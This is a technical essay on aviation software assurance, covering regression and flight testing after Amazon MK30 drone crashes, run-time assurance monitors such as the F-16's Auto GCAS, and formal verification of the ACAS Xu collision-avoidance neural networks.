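Engineers use regression testing to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. They trace which functions the change could affect, including those whose own code hasn't changed. They then rerun the tests for those functions on the new version, compare the results with the old ones, and add tests for what the change was meant to do.

Tests could miss a fault like the MK30's if they start after the step that causes it. If an engineer changes how the software converts lidar echoes into a height but leaves the landing logic alone, tests that give the landing logic ready-made heights will still pass, because they skip the changed code. The tests need to run from raw echoes through to the motor command. The echoes should preferably be recorded on flights in rain, dust and fog, since recordings from dry days would not reveal the problem.

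Testers can also start from the outcome they want to rule out, as with the Qantas data spikes. They could simulate a drone hovering at 200 feet, insert false ground echoes lasting from 0.1 to 10 seconds, and fail the software if the motors ever stop. They can repeat the test after every update.

Flight tests come last. FLYING reported that Amazon was testing a software upgrade when the two drones crashed, so the test programme exposed the fault on a closed range instead of over houses. But finding the fault this way took two crashes and depended on the conditions that triggered it occurring during the tests.

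### Approval and test hours

The FAA approves these drones differently from airliners. Amazon delivers under Part 135, the rules for small commercial operators, with an exemption from some of the usual requirements. Its operations specifications set out which aircraft it may use and for what. The FAA amends them as the service changes, and *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025) examined the environmental effects of adding MK30 testing and training at Pendleton.

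Amazon has also used Pendleton for durability and reliability flights, which the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2022) covered two years before the MK30 entered service. In these tests, the manufacturer must fly the complete drone for a required number of hours, in conditions like those it will meet in service, without a serious failure. The method treats the drone largely as a black box, so it can catch a weak motor mount or a fading battery without anyone tracing each line of code to a requirement.

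By the 3/n rule, 300 failure-free hours can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100 per hour, and 3,000 hours can rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000. The lower of these rates is still a million times the airliner target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure. However, a drone can fail far more often than an airliner before it poses the same risk to life, because it carries nobody and often crashes without hitting anyone.

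A crash rate that sounds low for one drone may be high for a fleet. Amazon said in November 2026 that its drones were making nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. At 67 miles an hour, a round trip to the edge of the MK30's 7.5-mile range takes about 13 minutes, so the fleet flies at most about 1,300 hours a day, not counting time spent hovering. Even a 3,000-hour test without a crash could not rule out a rate of one crash per 1,000 hours, at which the fleet could lose more than one drone a day.

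A fleet of this size accumulates 3,000 operating hours in under three days, so its service record soon provides far better evidence than the original test. Showing that the fleet meets the airliner target would still take more than 6,000 years of operation without a failure.

The assumptions behind the 3/n rule can easily fail, as they did in the two December crashes, which happened four minutes apart and followed a software update. After an update, earlier test hours count as evidence only to the extent that engineers can show, through regression testing, that the update did not change the tested behaviour.

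### Later accidents

The next crash at Pendleton, on 21 February 2025, involved nearly the opposite behaviour. Amazon was testing the MK30's "safe contingent landing", in which a drone with a problem looks for a clear place to land. Staff had put a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended, struck the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. It did not explain why the drone took off again. The MK30 had hit the cart while avoiding the other drone, and testing the two hazards separately would miss that combination.

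On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, while flying for customers. NTSB Reports' *Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent site's copy of the factual report, gives the timing. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, and their scan at about 6:58 that morning found no obstruction. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone, on a route planned at about 200 feet, struck it at 9:49, and the second hit it while the crane operator was still looking into the first strike. Both aircraft suffered substantial damage and battery fires.

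The factual report does not give a probable cause, but the timing shows a gap in the procedure. A crane can go up in half an hour, and the next scan was not due until around midday. More frequent scans would shorten the gap but not eliminate it. A simpler measure, diverting other drones from the route as soon as one stopped responding, could in principle have prevented the second collision. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. Amazon announced the next day that it would resume flights that Friday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

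The public evidence on the other accidents is mostly video, company statements and preliminary notices. In February 2026, an MK30 on a delivery run hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that nobody was hurt and the building had minimal damage, but gives no cause.

Amazon drones hit cables while climbing out of customers' gardens in two similar accidents a year apart. On 18 November 2025 in Waco, Texas, a drone clipped an internet cable and then made a safe contingent landing. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB decided that the event did not warrant one. On 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, Michigan, a drone hit a fibre-optic cable after making a delivery, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. The FAA reported in a preliminary notice that the drone struck the cable and the garage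 and became entangled in power lines, while Amazon said it had "landed on a resident's garage" and called such incidents extremely rare. The FAA and NTSB are both investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026), and have yet to establish whether the drone failed to detect the cable or detected it and climbed anyway.

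## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a simple system that overrides a complex one

The MK30's software could stop the motors at 200 feet because no independent system overrode it. Run-time assurance adds one. A trusted monitor checks a less trusted function and switches control to a trusted recovery function before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, where the less trusted function is the pilot. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, developed Auto GCAS with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service in 2014.

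In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted the same over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

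### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

The computer repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began almost at once.
2. It compares that path with the ground ahead, using GPS and a stored digital map of the terrain.
3. If the path clears the ground by a set margin, the computer leaves the pilot alone and starts again.
4. If the path would cut into the margin, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.
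5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, it returns control to the pilot.

The computer therefore waits until the last moment when the recovery would still work. The pilot does not have to act, but can override the manoeuvre.

The designers gave the system three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a fighter spends almost all its flying time in no danger of hitting the ground, and a sudden 5 g pull during that time could injure the pilot or send the aircraft into another one in its formation. Pilots are also likely to switch off a system that keeps interrupting their low-level training, which would leave them without its protection.

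### Choosing the moment to switch

An F-16 diving at 20 degrees and 200 metres per second, with its wings level over flat ground, loses height at 200 × sin 20° ≈ 68.4 metres per second. If the pull-up starts half a second after the computer decides to pull up, the aircraft drops 34.2 metres during the delay.

In a 5 g pull, the wings produce a force of five times the aircraft's weight. Roughly 1 g of this supports the aircraft, and the remaining 4 g curves its path upwards. At 200 m/s, the path is an arc of radius r = v²/4g = 200²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres. Levelling out along that arc from a 20-degree dive takes r(1 − cos 20°) ≈ 61.5 metres of height. The whole recovery takes about 96 metres with a half-second delay and about 130 metres with a one-second delay. If the software assumes half a second but the controls take a full second, the aircraft hits the ground.

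Starting the recovery at 130 metres in every case would cause some nuisance activations. For example, a pilot who intends to begin a 5 g pull at 110 metres would level off nearly 50 metres above the ground, but the system would take over about 0.3 seconds before that pull. Starting three seconds earlier than necessary would raise the threshold from 96 metres to about 300 and interrupt many ordinary low-level manoeuvres.

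The calculation assumes constant speed and a pull that reaches 5 g instantly. A real aircraft takes time to build up g, and if it is banked or upside down it has to roll first, losing roughly another 68 metres of altitude for each second of rolling. The ground may also rise ahead of it, and both the map and the GPS position contain errors. The system needs a margin to cover these, but a larger margin makes nuisance activations more likely.

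### Saves and a known miss

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither total is dated, but both are higher than the 10 aircraft and 11 pilots the laboratory reported when the latest confirmed save was in July 2020.

Counting saves requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The F-22 has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin was sure of only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Pilots may also contribute to a recovery. In two saves over Nevada in 2020, the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The Safety Center told Popular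 Science that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped, but it still credited the system with saving their lives.

According to Air Combat Command, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups with no failures in 103 test flights before it entered service. The 3/n rule applies to activations as well as hours, so these results can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 activations under conditions like those tested. The Air Force Research Laboratory makes the much stronger claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Checking that figure would require counting the crashes that happened with the system installed as well as the saves.

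One such crash happened near Osan Air Base in South Korea on 6 May 2023. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, an F-16 lost part of its electrical power in cloud 11 seconds after takeoff. The main horizon display kept moving but showed wrong values and gave no warning that it had failed. The power loss also disabled Auto GCAS, along with a recovery function that a disoriented pilot can trigger by hand. Unable to tell which way was up, the pilot descended too low to recover and ejected 710 feet above the ground, sustaining minor injuries.

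Leaving Auto GCAS on could have been dangerous, because without a reliable horizon, a system that rolls the aircraft "upright" and pulls may pull it towards the ground. Switching off was therefore consistent with the first priority, to do no harm, but the fault that misled the pilot also removed his protection. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor in Taiwan, said that Auto GCAS has a similar weakness because it takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't act if that computer fails.

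Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reported that Taiwan had 139 of these upgraded older jets, none with Auto GCAS. Their flight controls are partly analogue, so engineers had to adapt a system designed for digital ones. *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (自由時報, 2026) reported that the United States released new flight-control software for testing in July. In December, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reported that Israel also planned to fit the system to its F-16s soon.

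### From Auto GCAS to a general method

Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as one case of a general design. A primary controller, either a person or a program, issues a command. A run-time assurance mechanism passes the command on if it is safe and otherwise replaces or modifies it.

They distinguish between two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The safe set contains only those from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. In their example, a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time. For the diving F-16, any height above the ground is in the constraint set, but the safe set starts at about 96 metres. This boundary depends on the recovery manoeuvre. With a 3 g pull instead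 of a 5 g pull, the safe set would start at about 157 metres.

A monitor has to switch before the aircraft leaves the safe set. One common design simulates what the untrusted controller will do over the next few seconds and takes over if that breaks a rule. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this design can take over too late. A monitor simulating the F-16's current course one second ahead would first predict a crash at 68 metres, but the aircraft would already need 96 metres to recover. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by simulating the recovery instead.

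Switching at the edge of the safe set can also be more cautious than necessary, because the primary controller may be able to do something the recovery function cannot. A pilot prepared to pull 7 g needs only about 41 metres to level out, but a monitor can't count on the pilot doing so. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, to find better switching rules. They set the penalties so that any optimal rule with a non-negative total reward must be safe. In most of their simulated scenarios, the primary controller kept control for longer than under existing methods. The safety guarantee applies to the model of the aircraft, so it may not hold for the real aircraft if the model is inaccurate.

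Lui Sha and colleagues developed the most widely used form of this design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simple verified controller, and decision logic that switches between them. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 turns the idea into guidance for aircraft. It describes a complex function whose behaviour engineers want to bound, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. An applicant who follows the practice still needs approval and has to agree with the regulator what evidence each part needs.

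### Filtering commands with a control barrier function

A run-time assurance system can also adjust the primary controller's commands continuously instead of replacing them all at once. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, h(x), which assigns a number to each state x of the aircraft. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands for which

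dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller, and at the edge, where h is zero, it may not shrink at all. Even if the controller always uses the full allowance, the margin decays as e^(−κt) and never reaches zero.

Suppose a small drone must stay above a certain height, h is its distance above that floor in metres, and κ is 0.5 per second. At 40 metres above the floor it may descend at up to 20 metres per second, at 10 metres at up to 5, and at 1 metre at up to 0.5. If the autopilot commands a faster descent, the filter substitutes the closest permitted rate. This works because a small drone can change its rate of descent almost at once. A diving F-16 can't, so h would have to measure the height remaining after a full recovery instead of the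 current height.

Hobbs and colleagues note that such filters change the original command smoothly and as little as possible. That suits an autopilot better than a fighter pilot, who might prefer one firm intervention near the limit to frequent small corrections on the way down.

### Recovery without a pilot

Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a route to certifying autonomous controllers. Engineers verify the safety mechanism separately from the primary controller, so the proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and they don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. This is attractive for learned components, which developers often retrain. The X-62A, a test aircraft that has flown agents trained by reinforcement learning, has this kind of protection.

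The record of Auto GCAS comes from aircraft flown by trained pilots, who rarely need rescuing, so it does not show that a monitor could make a much less reliable controller safe enough. Suppose a learned controller needed rescuing once every 100 hours. If the monitor failed in 1 of 560 activations, the highest rate consistent with the flight tests, the aircraft would crash about once every 56,000 hours, roughly 18,000 times the target rate for catastrophic failures in airliners. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

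NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, which took part in the Auto GCAS work, has applied the approach to uncrewed aircraft in its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). EVAA has separate monitors for hazards such as the ground, other aircraft and boundaries the aircraft must not cross. Their recovery manoeuvres can conflict. For example, climbing to avoid a hill might take the aircraft into another one's path or out of its permitted area. A decision module, which NASA calls a moral compass, ranks the possible consequences and selects the response. On an F-16, the pilot makes most of these judgements. EVAA is a research system, and its ranking is a set of requirements that engineers can get wrong.

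Garmin's Autoland, which uses conventional software, shows that a recovery function can do far more than pull up. The FAA first approved it in 2020, for a single-engine Piper. If the pilot is incapacitated, a passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate itself. It selects an airport based on distance, runway length, weather and fuel, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands the aircraft and shuts down the engine. According to Garmin, the first complete use in an emergency was in December 2025, when a twin-engine King Air landed near Denver after losing cabin pressure. The operator said the two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on.

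That landing shows that the function can work outside a test programme, though one success is very little evidence about its failure rate. Autoland needs many minutes, enough fuel and a suitable runway within reach, whereas Auto GCAS needs only a few seconds and clear air above. A delivery drone that loses a propeller over a street may have no safe recovery at all (an empty safe set), however good its monitor is.

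### How much reliability a monitor can add

Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of a main controller and its monitor, because both may fail in the same difficult situation. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way around this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They ask how likely the monitor is to contain any flaw that could make it fail in service, instead of how often it fails. The bound is

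P(both fail) ≤ P(main channel fails) × P(monitor is imperfect).

If the monitor is perfect, it and the main channel can't both fail. If it is imperfect, the bound is calculated for the worst case, in which the monitor fails every time the main channel does. The probability that the main channel fails can be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, because whether the monitor has a flaw is settled before the flight begins and does not change how often the main channel fails.

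If the main channel fails once in 10,000 hours and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, both fail at most once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of imperfection would have to be 1 in 100,000. That chance is a degree of belief based on how simple the monitor is and how thoroughly engineers have verified it, because nobody can measure it by flying. This is the main reason to keep monitors simple.

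The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be connected, for example because both teams worked from the same mistaken requirement. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that defeats both channels, that chance dominates the result, however small the product of the other two numbers. The bound covers only design flaws, so hardware faults such as the power loss at Osan have to be added separately.

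Littlewood and Rushby treat unwanted activation of the monitor as a separate kind of failure. Its rate is the chance that the monitor has a flaw that can cause false activations, multiplied by how often that flaw would cause them. The main channel's reliability doesn't affect this rate, because a faulty monitor can interrupt a controller that is working perfectly. If the chance of such a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the flaw would cause one false activation every 1,000 hours, the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the rate at which both channels fail in the example above.

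Engineers compare the two risks by weighting the rate of each type of failure by the harm it causes. A false pull-up in an F-16 at high altitude may do little harm, whereas the unwanted activations of MCAS soon after takeoff were disastrous.

### What the monitor cannot sense

A correctly programmed monitor can still miss a hazard that its sensors or maps do not show. A terrain database contains hills but not a crane that went up that morning, such as the one two MK30s hit in Arizona. The monitor needs a source of hazard information that does not fail when the primary controller's does. At Osan, the attitude data failed for both the pilot and Auto GCAS.

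Learned perception makes a simple monitor harder to build. A conventional program can use GPS to calculate an aircraft's height above a mapped hill. But if a network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, as TaxiNet does for taxiing, the monitor needs either a second source for the position or a way to detect images unlike those used in training.

### Verifying the monitor's own software

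The monitor's code also has to do what its designers specified. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer writes a short description of the condition to watch for, such as the last five temperature readings averaging below 18 degrees. Copilot translates the description into a program in C, a language common in embedded computers, and this translation can introduce errors.

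*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that formally verifies each translation. It represents the original description and the C program as mathematical formulas. It then tries to prove that if the two start a step in matching states and receive the same input, they trigger the same alarms and end in matching states. Since their initial states also match, a successful proof covers every step for any sequence of inputs. The tool also checks either that the C program can't crash or that it crashes only where the original would.

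The team found several bugs in Copilot while developing the tool, all since fixed. In one, a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for zero in the C program, where the Copilot description required 0. A monitor that used this function to check which side of a limit the aircraft was on could have been wrong exactly at the limit. Other bugs involved unsafe use of memory. The project took just under a year, so this kind of checking seems practical for small monitors. Because the tool analyses an intermediate form of the compiled C program, engineers still need other evidence that the final conversion to machine code is correct.

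Scott and colleagues distinguish this verification from validation, which checks whether the monitor enforces the property its designers wanted. CopilotVerifier would accept a ground-collision monitor that correctly implemented a specification assuming a half-second delay, even if the aircraft's controls took a full second to respond. Finding that mistake requires measuring the delay on the aircraft.

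## ACAS Xu: mathematical proof about a collision-avoidance neural network

CopilotVerifier can check a monitor because an engineer has already described what the monitor should do. A neural network has no such description, but researchers can try to prove properties of the equations that make it up. Formal verification of a network is a mathematical proof that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set.

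Much of this research uses 45 small networks from work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes them as one of the field's most popular benchmarks. The networks are a research prototype, not the fielded system. ACAS Xu itself has its own industry standard (DO-386), and its developers have concentrated on a large lookup table.

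### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Testers flew it on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014.

To build the table, the designers modelled how an encounter might unfold, with penalties for collisions and for disruptive alerts. A computer then worked backwards from the possible endings to score every advisory in every situation. For turns, there are five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The scores depend on seven inputs:

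- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder from the drone
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically
- the previous advisory

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* why they wanted to replace the table. Even after its designers had cut it by a factor of 180, the table held five scores for each of 120 million states, and these 600 million numbers took up more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and the team estimated that the table would have to shrink below about 120 megabytes to suit existing ones.

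They trained a network to reproduce the scores, with extra penalties for errors that could change which advisory scored best. Their first network needed only 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table on the best advisory in 2 per cent of states, but it took 50 times as long to run. They therefore divided the table by previous advisory (five options) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values), and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations, so only one small network has to run at a time.

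Each network takes the five remaining inputs and gives five scores. The version that most verification researchers use has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, or 300 in all. Each network has 13,305 weights and offsets, and the whole set has about 600,000, which again comes to 2.4 megabytes.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.472 in 10,000 with the table and 1.451 in 10,000 with the final networks. If every encounter counted equally, the difference would be 21 cases in 10 million, too few to show that the networks are safer. Because simulations cannot cover every possible state, Julian and colleagues suggested adding formal verification.

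### How to verify a ReLU network

A verifier looks for an input that breaks the property. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property. Take a network with one input, two ReLU units and the output

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where x lies between 0 and 2. Suppose engineers need to know that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each part separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. So y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5. An output of 2 would require x to be 2 in the first unit and no more than 1 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x.

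A verifier can do better by splitting the problem according to whether each unit is active. The first unit always passes x through, because x is never negative. The second gives two cases:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit gives zero. Then y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, the second unit is active. Then y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is 0 to 1, so the property holds. The proof works because within each case the whole network is a single linear formula, in which the two x terms cancel. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because separate ranges for the two units would still allow y to reach 2 in the second case.

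With 300 units, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and a practical verifier has to avoid most of the case splits.

### Reluplex and its results

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) adapted the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The program, also called Reluplex, gives each unit one variable for the ReLU's input and another for its output. These variables can temporarily hold values that don't match the ReLU function, and the program corrects the mismatches one at a time.

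In the small example, the program would look for an x that makes y at least 1.5. It might start with outputs of 1.5 from the first unit and 0 from the second. For the first unit to output 1.5, x must be 1.5, but then the second unit should output 0.5, which lowers y to 1. Raising the first output to 2 means raising x to 2, where the second unit outputs 1 and y is again 1. After repairing the same unit five times, the program splits on that unit and finds that y stays below 1.5 in both cases.

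Each split also tightens the bounds on other units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the rest. In a test of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all of them, the slowest in 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

They then tested ten properties that mattered more for the aircraft. These are some of the results:

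| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
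| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The times are for a 2017 proof-of-concept program. For the first property, it needed about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, an average of about 37,000 per network, which is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

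The team responded differently to the two properties that turned out false. The last one exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to correct this by retraining. The second was false because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even though the intruder is far away. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable and the property was at fault, so they left the networks unchanged.

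Katz and colleagues also tested how far small changes to an input could alter the advisory. At one input, they proved that changing each of the five values by up to 0.025 did not alter the advisory, but they found a change of no more than 0.05 that did. Each proof covers only inputs near one chosen point. The team could prove a similar result for all inputs only on small networks.

### Rounding errors in proofs

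A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Reluplex does not guarantee this, because it rounds its numbers. It uses a more precise format than the common 32-bit one, but it may perform millions of operations, and the rounding errors can build up until it wrongly dismisses a real counterexample. Using exact fractions would avoid these errors but is usually at least ten times slower.

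Katz and colleagues had their verifier measure the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuild its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. They acknowledged that this increased confidence but did not ensure soundness. They suggested either repeating the final calculation in exact arithmetic or having the verifier write out a proof that a separate program could check. With the second option, engineers would have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

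Even if the proof used exact arithmetic, the network in the proof would differ from the one in the aircraft, because the aircraft's computer also rounds. The rounded result can depend on the order of the calculation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 from left to right, but subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. Two processors that add the same weighted inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different scores, and possibly different advisories if the top two scores are nearly equal. One precaution is to prove a stricter property than necessary, for instance that y stays below 1.49 when the limit is 1.5. This works if engineers can show that the rounding error is less than 0.01.

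Bak and Tran warn that floating-point error can make verifiers other than Reluplex unsound too, citing *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, a 2020 paper by Zombori and colleagues. They also cite the results of a 2021 competition between verification tools as evidence that such methods can be hard to scale to large, complex networks.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Proving the properties in the table above does not prove that the two aircraft will miss each other. A network proven to advise a turn when an intruder is straight ahead may still advise too gentle a turn, or reverse it a second later. Because each advisory changes the drone's course, and therefore the inputs to the next advisory, a safety proof has to cover the closed loop, meaning the network together with the motion of both aircraft.

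Bak and Tran tried to prove that this closed loop was safe by working backwards from collisions:

1. They defined a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation, and divided all such situations into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation had been shrinking.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
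3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks on each grid point, to see whether they would really have given the advisory that led to the collision. If not, they discarded the state.
4. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, that group was safe. If they got back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, they had found a path from a normal starting point to a collision.
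5. They replayed the path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft missed each other, they made the grid finer and tried again.

Rounding the inputs makes the networks behave like a large lookup table, so the method only has to run them, without analysing individual ReLUs. It would work on a network of any size with few inputs. A proof covers only the version with rounded inputs, whereas a counterexample is a failure of the original networks.

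The assumptions favoured the networks. The intruder flew straight at a constant speed, the drone also kept a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone followed every advisory exactly and immediately. Real flights involve gusts and delays, so a safety proof under these conditions would be of little use in judging them. A collision is more informative because a bad sensor or late response can't have caused it.

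### The unsafe encounters

The first search covered the networks' full operating range and usually found a genuine counterexample in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four encounters in detail.

In one case, a drone flying at 83 knots meets an intruder coming from ahead and to the left at 660 knots. The networks command a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the two aircraft still come within about 310 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that the drone can turn earlier. Even without a longer range, however, the same equations of motion show that a strong left turn held for 30 seconds would have left more than 5,000 feet between the aircraft.

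In the second, more worrying encounter, an intruder is overtaking at about 650 knots, and the drone, flying at 68 knots, is already clear of its path. Given the starting positions in the paper, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the drone had flown straight. Instead, the networks turn the drone right, back across the intruder's path, and the aircraft pass within about 250 feet of each other.

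The third involves a fast drone (571 knots) and an intruder that reaches the same altitude 75 seconds into the encounter. The failure is marginal because the final distance is 498.5 feet and the limit is 500.

The fourth takes 159 seconds, with the drone at 66 knots and the intruder at 231. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and the angle giving its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think the jump in the angle is the likely cause. If so, engineers could remove it by encoding the direction without a break, for example as the angle's sine and cosine.

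Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their results don't show whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters. The networks cover only turns. ACAS Xu can also order climbs and descents, which might have prevented some of these collisions.

### How much do rare failures matter?

No collision-avoidance system can prevent every collision. A faster intruder that chases the drone, for example, will catch it whatever the drone does. Designers therefore usually judge a system by how much it reduces the overall risk. By this standard, the networks' failures look rare. Bak and Tran ran random encounters across the whole operating range and found an average of 17 near mid-air collisions per 1.5 million encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and about 7 per 150 million when their altitudes initially differed.

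The intruders in the first three encounters were also flying faster than 600 knots, which few aircraft do. The fourth encounter is more realistic, because 66 knots is an ordinary speed for a small drone and 231 knots is ordinary for a light aircraft.

An average can also hide the kind of harm seen in the second encounter. A system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one has reduced the risk, but the one it caused is still unintended behaviour, which engineers need to know about to fix. Simulation is a poor way to find such cases. In 150 million random encounters at the same altitude, the fastest drone to have a near mid-air collision was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas Bak and Tran found one at 882 feet per second by working backwards.

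They did prove that the version with rounded inputs was safe for part of the range, when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder flew straight. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, which is faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the proof would apply to very few drones.

Other researchers have worked forwards, calculating everywhere the aircraft could go from a given start. They usually have to overestimate this region at each step, so a predicted collision may not be real. Julian and Kochenderfer used this approach in 2019 to prove the safety of a simpler set of networks, with both aircraft at fixed speeds, in 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method took about a minute for the larger networks at the same fixed speeds. However, Julian and Kochenderfer's method could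 also allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilot responses, which Bak and Tran left out.

### Keeping part of the table

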